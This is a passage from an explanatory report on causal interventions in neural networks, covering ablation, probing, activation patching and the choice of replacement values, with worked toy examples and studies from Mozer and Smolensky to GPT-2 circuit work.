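# Causal interventions for explaining neural network behaviour, from removing single units to distributions of interventions

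## What it means to intervene on a neural network

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher changes one of the network's internal values while it runs and measures how the output changes. This is the main experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. The simplest version switches off a single unit, much as lesion studies in neuroscience examine what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Later versions change many units together, or substitute a value recorded on a different input, and repeat the experiment over thousands of random variations.

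Neural networks are unusually well suited to intervention experiments. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe them as closed, deterministic systems in which every causal relationship between the parts can be inspected. Anyone with the weights can follow the arithmetic from input to output, but even reading all of it does not reveal whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Interventions are a way to answer such questions.

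### Units, layers and the forward pass

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Units that work in parallel on the same numbers form a layer, and their activations form the vector that the next layer takes in. One complete run from input to output is a forward pass.

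Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each token's position the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

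Within each layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every token up to the current one, extracts information from those tokens' streams, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. A block of ordinary units (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each position separately. At the end of the pass, a matrix converts the final position's stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

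OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A researcher can intervene on any of the 144 heads, on a single unit, on a whole layer, or on a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many units. In this report, "component" means any of these.

### Setting a value by force

To intervene on a component is to override its activation in the middle of a forward pass and let everything downstream recompute. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: do(h = a) means that the activation h takes the value a, whatever the input would otherwise have produced. The effect is the difference that this makes to some measure m of the output:

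effect of do(h = a) on input x = m(x) − m(x | do(h = a))

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call this quantity the indirect effect because h lies on the way from input to output. If m measures how well the network performs, a positive effect means that the intervention made performance worse. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the network's loss, where higher is worse, and subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number also means worse performance. Some papers use a different sign convention, so it is worth checking which one applies.

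*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a system of causal equations, one for each layer. The paper classes setting a neuron to zero as a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces one formula with another, for example by substituting a simple linear map for a group of units. The network contains no noise in either case, so the same input and intervention always produce the same number as output. The output varies randomly only if the researcher draws the inputs or the interventions at random.

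### Why looking is not enough

Recording activations is easier than changing them. Researchers usually study recorded activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from them, such as whether a noun is plural. An accurate probe shows that the property can be decoded from those activations, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples but nobody would conclude that the pond understands it.

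Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network in which two hidden units carry information about the input but have no effect on the output. The network adds three whole numbers i, j and k, each between 0 and 9. The three units in its hidden layer have activations i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is the sum of these activations weighted by 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the activations are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

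Suppose someone guesses that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, as a person might. In fact, only the middle unit affects the output. The first and third units have outgoing weights of zero, so changing their values never changes the output. For example, do(first unit = 9) leaves the output at 6. Yet a probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, and another recovers k from the third, so probing alone would seem to confirm the guess.

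A hand-built network proves only that this can happen. To study a trained one, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to judge the logical relation between two sentences full of quantifiers and negations, which it did with about 88% accuracy. They then looked for the places inside it that held the relation between the sentences' object phrases (such as "no bread" and "some stale bread"). Probes found this relation at nearly every location the team tried, but swapping activations between inputs showed that it affected the answer at only a few. Because probes can learn the task themselves, the team also subtracted each probe's accuracy on a meaningless control task, and the contrast remained.

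*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes several ways a probe can go wrong. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information it detects. Or the probe may be so flexible that it reaches high accuracy by fitting noise.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions that cover the objects, yet swapping in activations from another image at those positions changed the prediction. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the same positions, but swaps there no longer changed the prediction.

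A probe's weights alone are apparently not enough to tell which of the things it picks up are used by the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model into finer features, then removes different groups of them. Removing features chosen with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing those that lined up best with the probe's weights.

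Probes are still useful, because an intervention shows that a location influences the output but not what information it carries. The study of counting models acknowledges this limit of its own patching results. The Stanford group uses probes to shortlist locations for intervention, which seems an appropriate use of them.

### A network of three units

A smaller network than the adding one is enough to work through most of what can go right or wrong in an intervention. Its input x is 0 or 1 with equal chance. It has three units, h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = 1, and its output is

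y = h3 · min(1, h1 + h2)

The function min(1, …) caps the sum at 1. When x = 0, the units h1 and h2 are both 0, so their sum is 0 and y = 1 · 0 = 0. When x = 1, both units are 1, so their sum is 2, the cap reduces it to 1, and y = 1 · 1 = 1.

| x | h1 | h2 | h3 | min(1, h1 + h2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In logical terms, y is on when h3 is on and either h1 or h2 (or both) is on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that real transformers contain both the "and" and the "or" arrangement. A later attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the "and", while redundant backup heads behave like the "or".

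Observation alone shows that h1 and y are perfectly correlated, with y equal to 0 whenever h1 is 0. But do(h1 = 0) on the input x = 1 gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so y stays at 1 because h2 still supplies the 1. The average of y is 0 over inputs where one *observes* h1 = 0, but 1/2 over both inputs when one *sets* h1 = 0. Observation is misleading about h3 in the opposite direction. Because h3 never varies, it has no correlation with y, and a probe on it can guess x no better than chance. Yet do(h3 = 0) on x = 1 changes y from 1 to 0.

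Unlike the dead units of the adding network, h1 can affect the output. On x = 0, do(h1 = 1) gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, which changes y from 0 to 1. Millière and Buckner describe a philosophical account of causation in which one variable is a direct cause of another if *some* possible intervention on the first would change the second with everything else held fixed. By that standard, h1 is a cause of y. The first unit of the adding network is not a cause of that network's output, because no value we set it to changes that output.

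### The indirect-object task and the logit difference

Much of the evidence about interventions on language models comes from a single narrow task. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "John". The sentence introduces two people and then repeats the name of the giver, so the other person must be the indirect object, who receives the apple. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set up the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and traced the model's behaviour to a circuit, a subset of its attention heads that is mostly responsible for the behaviour. They generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. An experimenter therefore always knows the right answer and can change one thing about a sentence, such as a name or the order of the names, while leaving the rest alone.

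The usual score is the logit difference, here logit(John) − logit(Mary). It is positive when the model rates the correct name above the wrong one. It also has a direct reading in probabilities. The softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the same total, so in a comparison of two tokens the total cancels:

log p(John) − log p(Mary) = logit(John) − logit(Mary)

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56). The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to every other token that might follow, such as "the" or "her".

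One reason to use the logit difference is that it isolates the choice between John and Mary. A head that raises the logits of all names equally, because a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda give another reason. The residual stream is a sum and the logits are very nearly a linear function of it, so the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. Their effects on probability do not. By Heimersheim and Nanda's estimate, raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even less useful for exploration, since it changes only when a component's effect is large enough to change the answer.

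A weakness of the logit difference is that it rises both when the right name's score goes up and when the wrong name's score goes down. If the model strongly favours the wrong name, almost any damage that flattens its predictions will shrink that lead, and the logit difference will rise as though the intervention had restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names' scores separately. They also warn that results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. Knowing what a head does in a sentence about Mary and John in a shop does not establish what it does in a paragraph of French.

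GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards. Researchers still use the task partly because so many papers have used it before, which is the reason Li and Janson give for choosing it. It does let researchers compare different ways of intervening on the same sentences.

### From one intervention to a distribution

Each of the interventions on the three-unit network involved choices. Setting h1 to 0 does nothing on either input, and setting it to 1 flips the output on one of them. A researcher who tried only zero would have written h1 off. One response is to draw interventions at random from a stated distribution and report the average effect:

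average effect = E[ m(X) − m(X | do(I)) ]

Here X is a random input, I is a random intervention, and E is the average over both. I is drawn from a probability distribution called the intervention distribution, which can range over three things.

A distribution of interventions can range over replacement values. Li and Janson treat the replacement value as a random draw; always using zero, or always using the unit's mean, is the special case in which every draw is the same. If h1 is instead replaced with its activation on a second, independently drawn input, the replacement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y changes in one case out of four, when x = 0 and the replacement is 1.

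Researchers can also intervene on sets of units. Three units have 8 subsets, counting the empty one, and n units have 2ⁿ. Mueller and colleagues note that one could in theory test them all. For 144 attention heads, that would take more than 10⁴³ experiments, so in practice researchers have to sample subsets or search among them.

It can also range over pairs of inputs, with one input supplying the activation and the other receiving it. The three-unit network has only four ordered pairs, two of which combine different inputs. For their BERT experiments, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentence pairs and ran the swap for all one million ordered combinations of them at each location they tested.

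## Removing one unit at a time

The oldest way to intervene on a network is to remove one unit and see how much worse the network performs. Researchers call this an ablation, and they usually carry it out by setting the unit's activation to zero, although zero is only one possible replacement. The full procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the intact network on a test set and record its error.
2. Pick a unit and hold its activation at zero on every input.
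3. Run the test set again and record the error.
4. Restore the unit and move on to the next one.
5. After testing every unit, rank them by how much the error rose in their absence.

A network with n units needs n + 1 runs through the test set, one with the network intact and one with each unit removed. The network is not retrained between runs, so its weights stay the same. Each unit is restored before the next is removed, because otherwise the measurements would depend on which units had been removed earlier.

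Here is the procedure applied to the three-unit network on the input x = 1, where the right output is 1:

| Unit set to zero | y | Error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 · min(1, 1 + 1) = 1 | 0 |
| h1 | 1 · min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 · min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 · min(1, 1 + 1) = 0 | 1 |

The ranking puts h3 first, with h1 and h2 tied at zero. That is an odd description of a network whose only job is to copy x to the output. The two units that carry x look worthless next to one that never varies. (On x = 0 the output is 0 whichever unit is missing, so averaging over both inputs halves h3's score and leaves the order alone.)

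Each number in the table correctly measures the effect of removing that unit alone. The ranking does not show which units can be removed together. If both h1 and h2 are deleted, the network always outputs 0.

### From brains to connectionist networks

Neurologists were inferring function from brain damage long before artificial networks existed. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all his speech and found a lesion in the left frontal lobe. But strokes and injuries destroy whole regions. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is difficult for technical reasons, though they expect newer techniques that control individual neurons with light to help.

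Artificial networks are much easier to damage, and in the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled mental processes with networks of simple units, began to do so. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, for example, added random numbers to the weights of NETtalk, a network that had learned to pronounce English text, and its performance declined gradually as the changes grew. Such an experiment tests how robust the whole network is but doesn't show what any particular unit does.

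In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky complained that someone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed scoring each unit by how much it mattered, partly to understand the network and partly to trim it to a smaller "skeleton" that did the same job.

Mozer and Smolensky give several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may still be unimportant. The weights' effects may cancel out. The units that receive them may already be close to their maximum output, or may themselves have only weak connections to the rest of the network. Or the unit's activation may hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it. This last case describes h3, which a fixed 1 could replace without changing the output. Its high score in the table comes from replacing it with 0.

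### Relevance and its shortcut

Mozer and Smolensky define the relevance of unit i as the error without the unit minus the error with it:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

The ranking procedure computes this quantity. Its drawback in 1988 was the amount of computation it required. Scoring a whole network with n units and p training patterns takes on the order of n × p presentations, and Mozer and Smolensky wanted to repeat the scoring as they trimmed the network.

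Their shortcut starts by giving each unit an imaginary dial, which they call its attentional strength, αᵢ. The dial multiplies whatever the unit sends onward. If oᵢ is the activation of unit i, wⱼᵢ the weight from i to j, and f the unit's nonlinear function, then

oⱼ = f( Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ )

At αᵢ = 1 the unit behaves normally, and at αᵢ = 0 it has no influence on anything. Relevance is therefore the change in error as the dial goes from 1 down to 0:

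ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

Calculus gives the slope of the error at αᵢ = 1, which is the effect of turning the dial by a very small amount. If the error followed a straight line all the way down to αᵢ = 0, then a change of −1 in the dial would change the error by minus the slope. So the estimate is

ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes for training, can compute these slopes for every unit in a single backward pass. The α's stay at 1 throughout and appear only in the derivation.

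On the three-unit network with x = 1, the shortcut gives exact answers. Turning h1 down slightly leaves the sum well above the cap of 1, so the output's slope with respect to h1 is zero, as it is for h2. The output falls in direct proportion to h3, so h3 gets an estimate of 1.

The straight-line assumption fails if we remove h2 and double the weight on h1, so that y = h3 · min(1, 2 · h1). On x = 1, reducing h1 to 0.9 gives min(1, 1.8) = 1, so the slope and the estimated relevance are both zero. But removing h1 completely takes the output from 1 to 0. The estimate misses this effect because 2 · h1 stays above the cap of 1 when h1 is reduced only slightly.

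### A rule and an exception

One of Mozer and Smolensky's test networks has four binary inputs, A to D, two hidden units and one output. The output should be on when A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). After training, one hidden unit responds to the rule and the other to the exception. The rule unit ought to matter more, since a network with only that unit gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right.

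The estimated relevance agreed, averaging 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit over 100 training runs from different starting weights.

This worked only with a suitable measure of error. Mozer and Smolensky trained the network on the usual squared error but computed relevance from the absolute difference between output and target. When they used squared error for relevance too, the order reversed, and the rule unit scored 0.029 while the exception unit scored 0.033. The slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception still had the largest error and dominated the total.

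In a second network, the weights were a poor guide to relevance. The network had four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input alone was enough to solve the task perfectly, but the trained weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Those weights would suggest that the network relied substantially on the second and third inputs. Measured by actual removal, the first input had a relevance of 5.36 and the other three had almost none. The shortcut gave 0.46 for the first input and close to zero for the rest. Its scale was very different, but it ranked the same input first, and the trimming procedure uses only the order.

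To trim a network, Mozer and Smolensky remove the unit with the lowest estimated relevance, retrain, and recompute all the estimates before removing another. Recomputing partly solves the problem of h1 and h2. Once h1 is permanently removed, the relevance of h2 rises from 0 to 1, so a sensible procedure would not remove h2 next.

They also noticed that removing a hidden unit often left performance above their criterion even before retraining, although they had expected a network with spare units to spread its solution across all of them. This tolerance to removal makes it easier to shrink a network but harder to learn what a unit does by removing it.

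### Do selective units matter?

By the 2010s, researchers studying image classifiers had found many units that seemed to respond to something recognisable, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. It was natural to suppose that classification depended heavily on these units, and researchers could check this by ablating them.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ran the check at DeepMind in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They used a small network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and two convolutional networks. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the other on the much larger ImageNet collection. A convolutional network applies each of its filters at every position in an image, which produces a map of activations for each filter. The researchers treated each map as one unit.

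They scored units with an index borrowed from neuroscience. Let μ_max be a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its mean activation across all the other classes. Then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit that averages 4 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

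Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit and compared the resulting rise in test loss with the unit's selectivity. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values. The correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. They warned that studying networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

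The correlation of −0.428 pools units from all the layers. Morcos and colleagues report that selectivity increases with depth and that removing units from early layers does more damage. Those two facts would push a pooled correlation below zero even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When they computed the correlation layer by layer, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed none. It is therefore safer to conclude that selectivity did not predict importance than that it is harmful.

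Morcos and colleagues also compared two ways of silencing units in CIFAR-10 networks, clamping a growing number of them either to zero or to their mean activation over the training set. Clamping to the mean did significantly more damage, even though it seems like the less drastic change, so they used zero everywhere else. A possible explanation is that these networks turn negative values into zero, so units are often at zero anyway but may rarely be at their mean.

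### Averages and classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding about overall performance but objected to using overall performance as the measure. They studied networks that sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object or 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a place-recognition network lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

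A 23-point loss in one class is too small to notice in the overall accuracy. Every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the mean of the 365 class accuracies, and the loss lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

Zhou and colleagues therefore scored each unit by the largest drop in accuracy that its removal caused in any one class. In the last convolutional layer of the place network, more than half of the units scored over 10 points, and removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

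The damage to the worst-hit of 365 classes will always look fairly large, even if the removed unit is nothing special, because some classes fluctuate by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activation space at random, zeroing one of the new directions, and rotating back. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing an actual unit did. This is good evidence that the network's units are specialised in a way that arbitrary mixtures of them are not.

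Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on the worst-hit class. They also trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for each class. It was right 38% of the time on units from networks it had not seen, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Barrett and colleagues, who include one of the main participants in the dispute, put the correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop at only about 0.22 in magnitude. They point out that some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

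By this point the two sides largely agreed about the effects of removing a unit. Average loss is the right measure for deciding which units to prune. To learn what a unit does, it is better to measure the effect on each class separately, or on even smaller groups of inputs, because a specialised unit has most of its effect on a small part of the test set.

### Changing the training instead

Neither experiment could settle whether a network needs selective units. Removing a unit after training only tests a network that developed with that unit in place. And if several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, as with h1 and h2. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised both problems and tried changing how selective the units became during training instead.

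They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

The experimenter sets α, which here is unrelated to attentional strength. Negative values penalise selectivity and positive values reward it.

In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity at the best strength tried cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing selectivity further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to its original level. A CIFAR-10 network lost only about 2% of its accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tried, and at the strongest setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

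The penalty might only spread selectivity over combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combination of units and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty mostly suppressed selectivity, though perhaps not near the output.

These results are strong evidence that image classifiers can do well without much class selectivity in individual units. They do not help explain a particular network that has already been trained, because the penalty produces a different network with different weights throughout. Even if that network can recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, the bed unit is no less important to the network that has one.

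Later work suggests that the importance of class-selective units also depends on the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell in the early and middle layers. Removing the selective units from those layers reduced accuracy most near the start of training. Strongly penalising selectivity from the beginning did lasting harm to accuracy, but introducing the same penalty after one epoch had little effect.

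Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in a trained network remain from an earlier stage of training when they were useful. This fits earlier work, which failed to find much use for them. The conclusion does not extend to the layers closest to the output, where, throughout training, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones. The study covered only one architecture and one dataset, and it remains unclear why the first epoch is so sensitive.

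Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that units' class selectivity and average activity together better predict ablation damage in trained networks. They sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by these two measures, then removed one group at a time. In all four image networks they tested, removing the group that was both most selective for a class and most active did the most damage to performance on that class. Removing selective groups with low activity often did very little.

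Zeroing a unit changes the next layer's input by the unit's activation times its outgoing weight. If the activation is already close to zero, zeroing it changes little, however selective the unit is. A study that correlates selectivity with the damage from removing a unit, but ignores activity, will mix nearly inactive units with the ones that matter.

The same uncertainty arises in language models. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review the case of a well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracks whether a text is positive or negative. When a later team removed it, the network could still label sentiment almost as well. But in another study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos recommend making a precise prediction before running the ablation. For example,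 if a unit's selectivity for curves matters, removing it should reduce accuracy on round objects in particular, and the reduction should be larger for more selective units. They also recommend comparing this with the effect of removing a curve-selective *combination* of units, in case the network relies on combinations instead.

Redundancy can also hide units that a model depends on. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while zeroing three neurons, one after another. "Paris" remained the top answer with the first two zeroed, but its probability fell to 0.000005 once the third was zeroed as well.

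### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, examined how much a map built from removals would explain if the removals were perfectly clean, covered every part of the system and gave exactly the same result each time. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand completely, a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari game console.

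The simulated chip has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, and some of them stopped only one game when removed. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialised for that game.

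Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps to carry out some elementary operation, such as adding two binary digits, and none is specialised for Donkey Kong. Whether a game fails without a given transistor depends on which operations the game uses. The list of lethal transistors does not lead to the explanation a student of electrical engineering would give, which is that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs the operation on numbers held in registers and stores the result.

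Brain lesions are even harder to interpret, because other regions can take over the function of a damaged one. This did not happen in the chip, so more precise lesions would not have made the results easier to interpret.

A unit whose removal mainly hurts the classification of bedrooms and youth hostels resembles a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong from running. Zhou and colleagues also examined the parts of images that activated the unit most, and these showed beds, which is evidence that the unit detects them. Removing the unit showed that the network uses it to classify certain scenes. Without the images, the list of damaged classes would have been compatible with many other explanations of what the unit responds to.

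Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been doing one thing, such as repeating the same arithmetic operation at every step. Running a video game uses nearly everything a processor can do, and predicting arbitrary text uses nearly everything a language model can do. This is a good argument for narrow tasks like the one about Mary and John, where the experimenter can at least say, before removing anything, what the network has to work out.

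## Choosing what to put in a unit's place

Anyone who removes a unit from a network has to put a number in its place, because the units after it still multiply that number by their weights. Zero and the unit's mean are both standard choices, but they lead to opposite conclusions about h3. Setting h3 to zero breaks the three-unit network, while setting it to its mean of 1 changes nothing.

Some notation makes the options easier to compare. Let h(x) be a component's activation on input x, M(x) the output of the intact network, and M(x, r) the output when r replaces h(x). A capital R stands for a replacement that may be random. Li and Janson measure the damage with what they call the ablation loss gap:

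Δ = E[ L( M(X, R), M(X) ) ]

Here L is a loss that equals zero when the two outputs agree, and E averages over the inputs X and over any randomness in R. For language models they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact network gives token t the probability P(t) and the ablated network gives it Q(t), then

KL = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is large when the ablation makes a likely token unlikely.

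The gap measures distance from the intact network's output, whether or not that output is right. It takes fewer samples to estimate than a score against real text, because real text has only one next token at each point while the network's output is a whole distribution. The gap also can never be negative, whereas an ablated network can beat the intact one when both are scored against the right answers. This can happen if the missing component helps on other kinds of text at the expense of the task under study. However, a component that only adds random error to the predictions will look important, because removing it changes them.

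### Fixed values

Zero ablation uses the same replacement for every unit and every input:

r = 0

Replacing a unit's output with zeros requires no data beyond the test inputs. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out that zeroing the output of a transformer's head is the same as deleting the head, because the residual stream is a sum. They used this to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for one narrow task, which reduced the number of parameters by up to 82.77%. Zero is an obvious choice for pruning because the experiment reproduces exactly what the smaller network will do.

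Deleting a head can disrupt the later layers, though, because their weights were trained to work with a residual stream that includes the head's usual output. If part of that output is the same on every input, zero ablation removes the constant part along with the part that varies, which is the problem with h3.

One remedy is to train the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, so that later layers learn to handle zeros. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then accurately measures how much a component contributes. But dropout also tends to make a network spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to find out what each one does. Training a new network with dropout also does little to help a researcher understand an existing one.

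Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes the variation:

r = E[ h(X) ]

Using the mean has a mathematical justification when the output is linear in the activation, so that M(x, r) = c · r + b(x), and the loss is squared error. The gap is then c² · E[(h(X) − r)²], which is smallest when r is the mean of h(X). Li and Janson add that this argument fails once the computation after the component is nonlinear, and the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor replacement. For example, the mean of h1 is 0.5, a value h1 never takes. When x = 0, replacing h1 with its mean gives an output of min(1, 0.5 + 0) = 0.5, which the intact network never produces.

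When a constant replaces the output of an attention head in a transformer, the network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore used mean ablation for pruning as well.

Replacing an activation with its mean can preserve information it should remove if the mean covers too few prompts. Li and Janson took a separate mean at each token position, but their prompts about Mary and John vary in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They solved this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the first position unchanged, because every prompt starts with the same padding token and attention heads may read from it when no other token is relevant.

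### Replacements that vary

The replacement does not have to be the same every time. A researcher can add random noise to the original activation:

R = h(x) + Z, where Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

One option is to add noise to the unit's value, as researchers have done in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts. This needs no second input, but the result still contains the original value, and how much of it remains usable depends on the scale of the noise, σ. In the three-unit network, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to either h1 or h3 gives a mean squared error of about 0.005. The errors grow with σ, and nothing about the network determines which σ is right.

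Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, X′, drawn independently from the same distribution:

R = h(X′)

Every replacement is then a value that the component actually produces. This matters most for components such as attention heads, whose output is a vector, because the average of many vectors may not resemble any of them. But a single run is no longer informative, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

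The other difficulty is that the replacement may not fit the input it is put into. Li and Janson compare the indirect-object task with Greater-Than, another task for GPT-2 small, in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the Greater-Than prompts come from one template, so two random prompts differ only in the noun and the years. The indirect-object prompts come from many templates, so a random swap can put the activation from a verb where a name should be. The resample gap is relatively high on the indirect-object task and relatively low on Greater-Than. Resample ablation therefore partly measures how uniform the prompts are.

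Counterfactual ablation gets around this by choosing the second input to match the first:

R = h(π(x))

The function π changes the information under study and keeps everything else. For "Mary and John" it substitutes other random names, and for Greater-Than it changes the first year to end in 01, so that every completion is about equally valid. A variant, counterfactual mean ablation, replaces the unit's value with the average of h(π(X)) over all inputs.

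On tasks like these, counterfactual ablation isolates one piece of information well, but the two prompts must line up token by token. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every activation after "not" is shifted by one position. Swapping two sentences in a set of directions also breaks the alignment, as does misspelling a word, which changes how it splits into tokens. Researchers also have to devise π for each new task, and Li and Janson doubt that this will be possible for broad abilities such as grammar or arithmetic.

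### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that the rest of the network would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which may cause the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with the remaining components and produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

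They give the example of a classifier with only two possible inputs that relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information were removed, a sensible output would be a probability of 1/2 for each label, and the KL divergence from the original output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead replaces the component's activation with its activation on the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite, even though the component carries the same information in both cases.

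To measure how much a component contributes, we want the effect of deletion alone, but the gap also includes the effect of spoofing. In the three-unit network, we can separate the two effects by inspection. The constant h3 carries no information to delete, so the whole effect of setting it to zero is spoofing. Resampling h1 also deletes nothing that matters, because h2 holds the same information. When resampling changes the output, the network gives the answer for x = 1 on the input x = 0.

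Spoofing differs from putting the network into an unnatural state. On x = 1, do(h1 = 0) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, a combination that never occurs without intervention, but the output is still correct. Li and Janson count a replacement as harmless if the later computation processes it like the original.

### The best constant

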